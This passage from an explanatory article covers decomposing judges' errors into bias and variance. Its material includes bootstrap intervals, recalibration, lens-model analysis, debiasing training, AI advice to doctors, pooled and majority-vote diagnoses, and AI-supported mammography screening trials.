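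The accuracy gaps have no such simple correction, and the main safeguard is more judges per case. An analyst with nine answers per scan can check whether nine are enough by drawing three, five and seven of them at random and recalculating the bias each time. If the bias is still changing at nine, the audit needs more doctors. The analyst should run this check separately on scans where the benchmark and the majority agree and on scans where they don't, since the two distortions can offset each other in the average.

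### Putting intervals on the parts

Another set of cases or judges would have given somewhat different figures. Analysts usually estimate how different with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. From 100 scans, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some scans appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the three parts, repeats the whole process a few thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results for each part. Each scan's outcome, benchmark prediction and judgments must stay together, because the parts are differences between scores on the same scans.

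In the worked example, the best answer and the majority differ on 20 scans, and the best answer should be right on about 18 of those. Resampling the scans would give an interval of roughly 8 to 24 points for the bias and −2 to 7 for the variance. The variance interval includes zero, so 100 scans are too few to show whether a vote would help. They are just enough to show that bias is larger than variance, since the difference is 13.8 points with an interval of about 2 to 26. The analyst should calculate that difference inside each resample, because checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a cruder test. With four times as many scans, all these intervals would be half as wide.

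Resampling only the scans treats the doctors as fixed. If the doctors are a sample from a larger staff, the analyst has to resample them as well. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method for data in rows and columns, here scans and doctors. The computer resamples the rows and columns separately, then combines them. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), if a draw includes one person twice and one item three times, that person's answer to that item counts six times. The method also works when some doctors haven't read every scan.

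The resulting intervals are approximate, especially for small panels. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gets the variance exactly right for data of this kind. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) shows that the pigeonhole method becomes accurate as the numbers of rows and columns grow, for averages and other quantities that change smoothly with the data. A majority vote doesn't change smoothly, because one doctor's answer can flip it. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) lists the reliance on large numbers as the method's most important disadvantage in economics.

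Resampling judges also brings back the small-panel problem. Five doctors drawn with replacement from a panel of five include only about 3.4 different people on average, so their majority is less stable than the original panel's. If the resampled bias figures center well above or below the original estimate, the panel is too small for the interval to be reliable. With only five doctors, it is more informative to leave out each one in turn and check whether the larger part stays larger.

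These intervals don't account for a weak benchmark, which makes the bias look too small in every resample. Retraining the benchmark within each resample can account for chance variation in its training data, but not for evidence that the model never learns to use.

### Repeated runs of an AI model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the split to AI models by running the same model on each question, usually at least 30 times, and treating each run as a judge. They set task noise to zero, so any mistake in the answer key counts as bias. Their main measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated it mainly with a score based on the logarithms of the stated probabilities, which splits cleanly into bias and variance. They did not calculate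 it under right-or-wrong scoring, because the sign of the variance term changes from question to question, so average bias and average variance don't add up to the average error. When they averaged the probabilities from several runs, the bias stayed the same and the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, so averaging ten runs leaves about a tenth of it. All the runs come from one model, so a habit peculiar to that model counts as bias, whereas in a group of doctors a habit peculiar to one doctor counts as variance.

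## When bias is largest: retraining, correcting or replacing judges

If bias is the largest part of the error, the first remedy to rule out is hiring more judges like the present ones. Averaging k judges' answers gives an expected squared error of task noise + squared bias + variance / k, so adding judges reduces only the variance. Averaging 50 underwriters like the four in the earlier example would cut the variance from 125 to 2.5 but leave the squared bias at 100.

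Voting can reduce accuracy when most judges make the same mistake. On scans where only 30% of doctors give the best answer, a majority vote of nine doctors gives it 9.9% of the time. New judges help only if they don't share the mistake, perhaps because they trained somewhere else.

### Leans and misread cues

Some bias makes a group's answers too high, too low or too extreme across the board. This bias shows up in the answers themselves, so a formula can remove it without retraining the judges. The rest comes from the group giving some feature of the cases too much or too little weight, and correcting it requires teaching or a different decision rule.

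An invented example shows how to tell them apart. Four kinds of scan are equally common, and the doctors look only at the size of the shadow, ignoring calcium deposits that would explain the shadow.

| Kind of scan | Doctors' group answer | Best achievable prediction | Group answer minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shadow, deposits | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Small shadow, no deposits | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
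| Large shadow, deposits | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Large shadow, no deposits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The squared bias averages 0.065. Subtracting 0.2 from every answer reduces it to 0.025, so the lean accounts for 0.04 and the misread cue for the rest. No formula that uses only the doctors' answers can do better, because it has to give the same output for both kinds of scan that the doctors put at 0.4, and 0.2 is the best single number for the two. The correction also makes the answers for the last kind of scan worse, since the doctors had those right.

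An analyst fits such a formula to some closed cases and tests it on others. The simplest version is corrected answer = a + b × original answer, where a corrects answers that are too high or too low overall and b corrects answers that are too extreme or not extreme enough. For yes-or-no answers, the analyst moves the cutoff instead. In the newspaper quiz, this removed only 1.4 of the 4.5 points of bias.

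Recalibration takes little effort, and it's worth trying before designing a training course. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date. Doctors who learn that the hospital subtracts 0.2 from their answers may start adding 0.2, and the bias also changes when the staff or patients change.

### Finding the misread cues

If the doctors used deposits correctly, knowing whether a scan shows deposits wouldn't help predict the outcome once their answer was known. An analyst can check each cue this way by predicting outcomes from the group answer plus that cue. In the table, among scans that received the same answer, those with deposits turn out to be tumors less often than those without, so the doctors give deposits too little weight as a sign that a scan is harmless. This check needs answers given as probabilities. A plain "tumor" or "no tumor" throws away information, so cues would still predict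 the outcome even if the doctors had read them perfectly.

The lens model is an older and more thorough way to find misread cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it in the 1950s to study perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it in 1955 to clinical psychologists estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's answers. The first shows how much weight each cue should get, and the second shows how much the judge gives it. For bias in the sense used here, the second regression should predict the group answer instead, because a habit peculiar to one judge counts as variance.

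The traditional analysis summarizes the comparison in correlations:

- Predictability is the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions.
- Consistency is the correlation between the judge's answers and the second regression's predictions.
- Knowledge is the correlation between the two sets of predictions.

If the parts that the two regressions miss are unrelated, the correlation between the judge's answers and the outcomes is the product of predictability, consistency and knowledge. With values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, that correlation is about 0.50. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.56 and perfect knowledge to 0.72, so this judge needs to learn the right weights.

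Correlations don't detect consistent bias, however. Someone who values every car $5,000 too high has the same correlation with the true prices as someone who is exactly right. Hall and Oppenheimer's *Error Parsing* (2015) therefore measures the same components as absolute differences. Suppose a used car is worth $9,000. The best regression predicts $8,000, the judge's usual weights predict $12,000, and the judge says $11,000. The task noise is $1,000 ($9,000 against $8,000), the weighting error is $4,000 ($8,000 against $12,000), and the inconsistency is $1,000 ($12,000 against $11,000). The total error is only $2,000 because some of the differences cancel, so the components don't sum to the total as they do under squared error.

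They tried this on 109 people recruited online, who estimated the value of 25 used cars and the runs that pitchers allowed in 25 baseball games. Each person judged the same cases with two cues and with three. These are the average errors for the cars:

| | Two cues | Three cues |
|---|---|---|
| Task noise | $1,984 | $1,972 |
| Weighting error | $3,638 | $5,149 |
| Inconsistency | $1,530 | $3,217 |
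| Total error | $3,542 | $3,998 |

The third cue improved the regression by only $12, and people seemed to do worse with it, although the rise in total error was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). More importantly, the two ways of measuring error gave opposite results. With two cues, weighting error was more than twice as large as inconsistency when measured in dollars, but inconsistency was almost four times as large as weighting error in the correlational analysis. The first result would lead an employer to teach people what each cue is worth, and the second to try to make them more consistent.

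Hall and Oppenheimer recommend absolute differences when the size of the error matters and correlations when only the ranking does. But the dollar figure for weighting error includes any consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. A judge who weights every cue correctly but guesses $3,000 too high on every car would show $3,000 of weighting error, and a course on cues would not help that judge. Recalibrating the guesses before measuring weighting error avoids this problem. The regression was also fitted to the same 25 cars it was used to assess, which makes the task noise look smaller than it is.

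Hall and Oppenheimer suggest telling judges how large each part of their own error is, in dollars or runs, so that someone whose error comes mostly from how they weight the cues would get training on them. They did not test whether such feedback improves judgment.

### Teaching people to read the cues

Telling judges how each case turned out can mislead them because outcomes contain task noise. A doctor sometimes hears "wrong" after giving the best answer. After 25 scans of one kind, the share that turned out to be tumors is typically 8 to 10 points from the true chance, and real scans are harder to learn from because they differ in more than one way at once. Outcome feedback probably helps on simpler tasks, since Lin and colleagues found that people predicted reoffending better relative to algorithms when they heard each result immediately.

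Feedback on cues avoids this by telling judges directly how the cues relate to the outcome. Hall and Oppenheimer cite a 1989 review by Balzer and colleagues, which found that this information improves judgments, while information about how judges weight the cues does not. Hall and Oppenheimer suspect that the information about weights didn't help because researchers presented it as correlations, which few people can use.

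Teaching cues can take only minutes. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) spent about five and a half minutes teaching people to look for rare features when deciding whether two fingerprints came from the same person. A shared rare feature, such as a small enclosed loop in a ridge, is better evidence of a match than a shared common one, such as a fork. A control group took a short course on resolving conflicts.

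In the first experiment, with 99 novices, the trained group's sensitivity (the ability to tell matches from non-matches) rose from 0.84 to 1.01, while the control group's fell from 0.47 to 0.28. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups differed from the start despite random assignment, and about half of the trained group's relative gain came from the control group getting worse. In a later experiment, the lesson also helped professional examiners. Growns and colleagues measured sensitivity separately from any lean towards "same" or "different", and found that the trained novices also became somewhat readier to say "different". But sensitivity improves both when people read cues better and when they become more consistent, so higher sensitivity alone does not show that the training corrected misread cues.

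### Debiasing courses

Many courses target general habits of reasoning rather than the cues in one kind of case. In research on these courses, "bias" means a flawed way of thinking, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Researchers usually measure it with questions written to provoke the flaw. Fewer biased answers to these questions don't establish that the group's predictions at work have moved closer to the best achievable ones.

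*Debiasing Decisions*, by Morewedge and colleagues (2015), compared an instructional video with a video game that gave players practice and personal feedback. According to City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making*, the game reduced three biases by about 46% immediately and 35% over the long term, against 19% and 20% for the video. The game's advantage was smaller on three other biases, which it reduced by 32% immediately and 24% over the long term, against 25% and 19% for the video. The follow-up was at least two months later, a long interval for this field.

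Those tests were questionnaires. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether one of the games changed a decision that participants didn't connect with it. Graduate business students in Paris played for 80 to 100 minutes, on dates they had signed up for. In one of their ordinary classes, they solved an unannounced case about whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. A careful reading of the data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail. The analysis covered 290 students. Among those who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had.

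The students weren't randomly assigned, so better decision makers could have signed up for earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only students who played within three days before or after the case, and the gap was larger (72.7% against 48.0%). The effect also seemed to last, since students who had played 11 days before the case did not differ significantly from those who had played 43 to 52 days before, though the second group had only 57 members.

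The researchers did not measure the group's bias separately from total error, but their percentages allow a rough calculation for this one case. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the bias did not change, because the majority wrongly chose to race both with and without training. The trained students made fewer mistakes only because more of them disagreed with the majority. Under squared error, with "race" as 1 and "withdraw" as 0, the squared bias fell from 0.52 to 0.35 and the variance rose from 0.20 to 0.24. A team that decided by majority vote would therefore have gained nothing from the training, although an individual student would have gained a good deal.

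Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a shorter course to students of risk policy and to more than half of the analysts who assess national risks for one European country. The course took about 40 minutes and consisted of a lecture and a group discussion of the same racing case. Confirmation bias fell by about the same amount in both groups, although the analysts started with less of it.

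Heerma van Voss and colleagues had no untrained comparison group and gave the second questionnaire right after the course, so part of the improvement could have come from practice with the questions. They didn't examine the analysts' forecasts. Even after the course, the analysts' average score was above 0.35 on a scale where 1 means a biased answer to every question.

Teaching people to avoid cognitive biases has a small effect on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so the typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had design problems or reported too little to rule them out, and it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to decisions outside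 the classroom.

Longer courses may do better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes (397 in all). Students in the critical thinking class first committed to each rule in an easy case, such as someone who blames one chocolate bar for acne. They spent the rest of the semester on cases where the rule was harder to recognize. Four of the five biases fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the reductions lasted at least 16 months. The fifth, the gambler's fallacy, did not improve. The students chose their own classes, and the outcome was again measured by a survey of reasoning problems.

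### Training doctors on their own mistakes

The trial that comes closest to separating bias from errors in reading cues involved 800 American emergency physicians. Guidelines tell doctors in smaller hospitals to transfer severely injured patients to a trauma center, but doctors often don't. Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025), in *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, randomly assigned half the physicians to play a two-hour game in which characters reacted to the player's decisions about injured patients. The others got no extra training. Within a few weeks, the physicians treated up to 36 simulated patients.

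Physicians who had played the game failed to transfer 22% of the severely injured patients, compared with 38% in the other group. They also transferred more people who didn't need it. Patients with minor injuries made up 39% of their transfers, compared with 34% in the other group.

The researchers then used signal detection theory to separate two causes. Recognition is how well a physician distinguishes severe from minor injuries, and the threshold is how much suspicion the physician needs before ordering a transfer. The game lowered the threshold by 0.6 standard deviations and improved recognition by only 0.2. A rough calculation from these figures, using the usual bell-curve model, implies that physicians would miss about 37% of severe cases without the game and about 20% with it, close to the observed rates. Lowering only the threshold would have reduced the 37% to about 23%, while improving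 only recognition would have reduced it to about 32%.

So the game mostly corrected a bias against transferring patients. A hospital might get much of the benefit more cheaply by telling its doctors to transfer at a lower level of suspicion, if they would comply. But 94% of these physicians had already taken the standard trauma course, which teaches the guidelines, so telling them may not be enough.

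The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because 87% of the physicians in the game group used the simulation, compared with only 58% in the other group, although the researchers' checks for bias from missing data did not change their conclusions. The simulation also gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool* (2024), the plan for the whole trial, sets a harder test, which is whether the physicians transferred more of their real patients over the following year.

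Other recent studies give feedback on learners' own cases but mostly report total scores:

- *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) followed 1,066 medical students through 12,400 simulated cases with individual feedback. Misdiagnoses occurred in 20.1% of cases, and students justified their diagnoses better with practice. The study counted reasoning errors separately from misdiagnoses, which is unusual, but it had no comparison group.
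- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a randomized study of 12 residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52, those taught by an expert 54 and those who studied alone 38. With so few people, the study can't tell whether software is as good as an expert.
- *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) compares two studies of medical students. Training with AI improved their recognition of hip fractures but not their reading of chest X-rays. The first group had 100 practice cases and a yes-or-no question, while the second had 15 cases and several things to look for.

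None of these three studies estimated the best achievable prediction, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from less bias and how much from less variance.

### Advice from a model

A hospital can also show its doctors a model's prediction instead of retraining or replacing them. If the model reads the deposits correctly, its advice should remove the doctors' bias on those scans. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), junior residents found 56.9% of cancers alone and 61.6% with AI help. Senior residents improved from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports a similar pattern for brain scans, where AI raised trainees' rate of correct diagnoses from 30% to 55% but did not help specialists.

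Advice works less well for experts partly because much of it repeats what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that under squared error the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus the harm from misusing it. The main misuse they study is treating the advice as independent of one's own view.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and they relied on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the model read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation would believe it is 83%, so the model's advice can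 make the doctor more confident in a mistake they share.

Double-counting can make advice harmful even when it contains new information. Suppose a doctor has only 12 findings about a patient and a model has 6, including 5 that the doctor also has. All the findings are equally reliable. If the doctor's squared error without the model is 100, combining the 13 different findings correctly would reduce it to 92. If the doctor instead treats the model as independent, the doctor counts the 5 shared findings twice and the error rises to 104.

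In the theory of Amin and colleagues, the effect of AI advice therefore depends on how much of the model's information the person already has. When this share is small, even a careless user benefits. When it is moderate, a strong model helps but a weak one does harm. When it is large, a person using the advice never outperforms the better of the person and the model working alone. They also review an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

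People can also reject the advice, and they have most reason to do so on the cases where it would help them. A doctor who misreads deposits disagrees with the model mainly on scans with deposits, and to that doctor the model looks wrong. If a model always gives the best answer on the 20 scans where only 30% of doctors do, and the doctors who disagree accept its advice one time in five, 44% of doctors now give the best answer. The average doctor improves a little, but the majority is still wrong on all 20 scans, so the bias hasn't changed. The majority becomes right only when the doctors accept more than about 29% of the corrections.

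One safeguard against both problems is to collect the doctors' answers first, then combine them with the model's using a formula fitted to past outcomes, as the quiz researchers did when they built their benchmark. The formula accounts for how much the two overlap, so doctors don't have to estimate this themselves.

Another approach is to change what the judge sees. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a doctor who can use three tests whose correct weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor instead weights them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. With all three results, the doctor's average squared error is 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from having no tests. Hiding only the first test, which is the most informative, reduces the error to 0.0925.

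But a doctor who never sees the first test never learns how much weight to give it. If one use of a test were enough to learn from, showing all three would produce an error of 0.2525 once and none afterwards, while hiding the first would produce an error of about 0.09 every time. Teaching would then have the lower total error from the third patient on. Real learning is much slower, so it makes sense to hide a misread cue in urgent cases or from staff who rotate quickly, and to teach it to people who will do the job for years.

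### Replacing the judge

If people use advice badly and can't be taught to use it better in a reasonable time, the remaining option is to let the model decide alone. In the newspaper quiz, replacing the average reader with the network would have gained 11.3 points, much more than the 4.5 points of bias, because it would also have removed the variance. Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them, models alone will eventually outperform people assisted by them.

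To remove a judge's bias, a model has to learn from outcomes rather than from the judge's past answers. As Hall and Oppenheimer note, researchers have known since the 1970s that a regression fitted to a judge's own answers usually predicts outcomes better than the judge does, though the advantage shrinks for experienced judges. Such a model applies the judge's weights the same way every time, which removes inconsistency but preserves the judge's errors in weighing cues. A bank that trains software on its loan officers' past decisions would therefore reproduce their bias more consistently.

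Hall and Oppenheimer also cite Robyn Dawes's finding that rules that weight cues equally, or even randomly, often predict better than people. An organization without much data could therefore replace an overall impression with a short checklist, although equal weights would work poorly if one cue matters far more than the rest.

Replacing judges is hardest to justify when they have information the model lacks, as the stock analysts did when they forecast earnings one year ahead. A fitted formula that combines the judges' answers with the model's would keep that information. Replacement also makes later mistakes harder to notice, because a model can be wrong about a whole class of cases with no other judge to catch the error. An organization that replaces its judges should therefore keep some of them reviewing a random sample of cases.

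## When variance is largest: second opinions and pooling

When most of the avoidable error is variance, the judges' average answer is already close to the best achievable prediction, and the organization loses accuracy by asking only one judge about each case. Combining several answers recovers some of that accuracy, and how much depends mainly on whether the judges make their mistakes independently.

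### What averaging removes

A judge's answer on a case is g + d, where g is the group answer and d is that judge's distance from it. Across all judges, the distances average zero and their squares average V, the variance. The mean of k answers is g plus the mean of k distances. The square of that mean distance is the sum of k squared distances, each averaging V, and k(k − 1) products of two different judges' distances, all divided by k². If the judges err independently, the products average zero, so the variance falls to kV / k² = V / k. Averaging two judges halves the variance, and averaging ten cuts it by 90%. Squared bias and task noise don't change, because averaging changes neither g nor the best achievable prediction.

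If the distances of any two judges have a correlation of r, each product averages rV instead of zero, and the remaining variance is:

V × [r + (1 − r) / k]

When r = 0, this is V / k again, and when r = 1, the panel is no better than one judge. For values of r in between, the variance can't fall below rV, however many judges the organization adds.

Arbuzov works out the case of twelve evaluators whose lasting preferences correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together. The bracket is 0.9 + 0.1 / 12 = 0.908, so averaging the twelve reduces the error from those preferences about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging also shrinks the typical slip from one occasion to the next to 0.29 of one person's, because the evaluators' slips are unrelated. The panel's answers are therefore much steadier than a single member's but nearly as far off, and it would be easy to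 mistake the steadiness for accuracy.

The three-way split counts error that all the judges share on a case as bias, because that error is part of the group answer. So the correlation formula and the split describe the same thing. The four underwriters in the earlier example had a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 125, so they shared 100 / 225 = 0.44 of their avoidable error. Putting r = 0.44 into the formula, with 225 in place of V, gives 100 + 125 / k.

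A habit shared by only some of the judges counts as variance, and the makeup of the panel then matters more than its size. Suppose half of a hospital group's doctors work in a clinic that puts every tumor probability 0.1 too high, and the other half in a clinic that puts it 0.1 too low. Averaging four doctors from the same clinic leaves the error at 0.1, while averaging one doctor from each clinic removes it. Arbuzov simulated employers who each use three interviewers, some of them biased for or against one group of applicants. As the correlation between the interviewers' biases rose from 0 to 1, the group's share of hires varied more between employers, with the variation rising from about a third to a half of the group's share of applicants. Whether the interviewers averaged their scores or each had a veto made little difference to this variation.

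A plain average also loses information when judges notice different things. Suppose half of a group of patients have a tumor. One doctor notices a feature that raises the chance to 0.7, and another notices an unrelated feature that also raises it to 0.7. Their average is 0.7, but each feature multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give a chance of 0.84. The missing 0.14 counts as bias, although each doctor used the evidence they noticed perfectly. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) built a pooling method on this idea that estimates from the forecasts how much the forecasters' information overlaps. It beat standard pooling methods, which treat disagreement as measurement error, on forecasts of world events and on 416 students' guesses of people's weights from photographs. An organization with closed cases can get part of this gain by averaging first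 and then fitting the simple correction from the previous section, which would push an average like 0.7 further from 0.5.

### Majority votes

With yes-or-no answers, pooling usually means taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which happens 78.4% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so the vote is less accurate than a single judge.

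Real groups face both kinds of case, and their average accuracy hides the mixture. Suppose 90% of doctors are right on each of 60 scans and only 40% are right on each of another 40. The average doctor is right 70% of the time, but votes do much worse than the 78.4% suggests:

| Doctors voting | Right on the 60 easier scans | Right on the 40 misleading scans | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 16.0 | 70.0 |
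| 3 | 58.3 | 14.1 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 12.7 | 72.2 |
| 9 | 59.9 | 10.7 | 70.6 |
| 25 | 60.0 | 6.2 | 66.2 |

Three doctors are enough to get most of the gain on the easier scans. Adding more votes mostly makes the wrong answer more certain on the misleading scans, where dissent had been reducing the error. A hospital that hired 25 doctors because three did better than one would end up less accurate than it was with one.

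Changing the number of votes required can make a group accurate even when its majority is usually wrong, because the minority votes can still be informative. Suppose each doctor spots only 40% of tumors but raises a false alarm for just 5% of healthy patients, with independent errors. A majority of nine would detect 27% of tumors. If two votes were enough to order more tests, the nine would detect 93% and raise false alarms for 7% of healthy patients, compared with 5% for a single doctor.

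### Pooled readings in medicine

Most of the evidence on pooling in medicine comes from simulated panels, in which researchers combine readings that doctors made separately. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings by 101 American radiologists of 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. For each panel size up to 15, the researchers drew radiologists at random 2,500 times, combined their readings and scored the result. One rule for combining readings was a simple majority. Another, the quorum rule, called a woman back for more tests if the share of radiologists who wanted to do so reached a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on half the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

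The average radiologist called back 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. Panels of five, with the threshold set to keep false alarms about the same, called back 86.1% of the women with cancer. With the threshold set to keep cancer detection about the same instead, the panels cut false alarms to 22.6%. Gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

If the radiologists had all performed at the average rates and erred independently, a simple majority of five would have detected about 91% of cancers with about 21% false alarms. The real panels also improved both rates, whichever rule the researchers used, but even with tuned thresholds they reached neither figure. Many radiologists evidently misread some mammograms in the same way, and pooling can't correct those errors. The setting also makes pooling look somewhat better than it would in practice, since the radiologists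 were reading a test set and flagged a third of the healthy women, far more than would be acceptable in a screening program.

Pooling helps more when there are many possible answers. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, used 1,333 written cases from an online platform, the Human Diagnosis Project. Ten people had diagnosed each case independently in their own words. Software matched different names for the same disease and then pooled the answers. According to *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and pools of ten were right 76% of the time. Groups can do this well even when their members are usually wrong, because wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another. If four doctors out of ten name the right disease and the other six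 name six different ones, the right disease is still the most common answer. On the same platform, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

### When judges differ in skill

On average, the simulated mammogram panels beat even their best member. That doesn't happen when one member is much better than the others. Suppose three doctors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their average is 70%, as in the first voting example, and their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average doctor but almost 11 points worse than the best one.

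A follow-up led by Kurvers and described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* tested this on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. Whatever the group size, pooling beat the best doctor in a group only if the doctors had similar accuracy. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the spine and concludes that a hospital with no record of individual accuracy should pool its doctors' readings, because pooling still beats a doctor picked at random.

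A hospital that does have such records can weight the votes. Wolf and colleagues gave each radiologist a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's past accuracy. For the three doctors above, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best doctor always outvotes the other two and the panel is right 90% of the time. In the mammogram data, where the radiologists differed less, weighting was only slightly better than the unweighted quorum rule.

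Differences in skill also complicate the idea that judges should all apply the same standard. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays in hospitals that assign patients to them more or less at random. Diagnosis rates varied widely, and the radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer. The economists estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses, and that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm. A less skilled radiologist who holds that view is right to diagnose more people as a precaution.

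A uniform rule can then do harm, as an invented example shows. Ten of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia in anyone whose chance of having it is above 10%.

| | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist: suspicious images | 10 | 8 |
| Skilled radiologist: all others | 90 | 2 |
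| Less skilled radiologist: suspicious images | 10 | 4 |
| Less skilled radiologist: doubtful images | 20 | 3 |
| Less skilled radiologist: all others | 70 | 3 |

The skilled radiologist diagnoses 10 patients, with 2 false alarms and 2 misses. If a miss counts as much as 9 false alarms, these errors total 2 + 2 × 9 = 20. The less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose the doubtful group as well, 30 patients in all, with 23 false alarms and 3 misses, for a total of 23 + 3 × 9 = 50. An audit would show that one diagnoses three times as many patients as the other, and the hospital might order everyone to diagnose 10%. That would remove the variance in diagnosis rates but raise the less skilled radiologist's total to 6 + 6 × 9 = 60. Chan and his co-authors conclude that policies that improve skill do better than uniform guidelines. So an organization should find out whether its judges differ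 in accuracy before it makes them agree.

### Double reading of mammograms, with and without AI

Screening programs in Europe have long had two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discuss the ones they disagree about. A split between two readers leaves no majority, so the effect of the second reading depends on how disagreements are settled. At the average rates in the American data, and if readers' errors were independent, calling back every woman whom either reader flags would detect 94% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 56%. Calling back only women whom both readers flag would detect 58% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 11%. Wolf and colleagues note that double reading generally detects more cancers than single reading, while false alarms go up or down depending on the policy. They also warn that one reader can sway the other during discussion, which a vote among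 separate readings avoids.

Double reading is expensive, since under 1% of British screening images show signs of cancer, so researchers have tried to give part of the work to AI. The largest completed trial of this approach is MASAI in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after the screening missed them.

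| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists. It also says that AI support cut later cancer diagnoses (interval cancers) by 12%, which is more than the trial established. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a modest increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support is no more than 20% worse than double reading, and it did. The gain in detection has firmer statistical support (p = 0.031), though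 the trial can't show whether it came from the choice of which images got two readers or from the marks on the images.

Britain began a larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and has £10 million of funding (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will run at 30 screening sites, and at least one radiologist will still read every image (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). If the trial succeeds, some images may need only one human reader. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

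### Panels that include AI models

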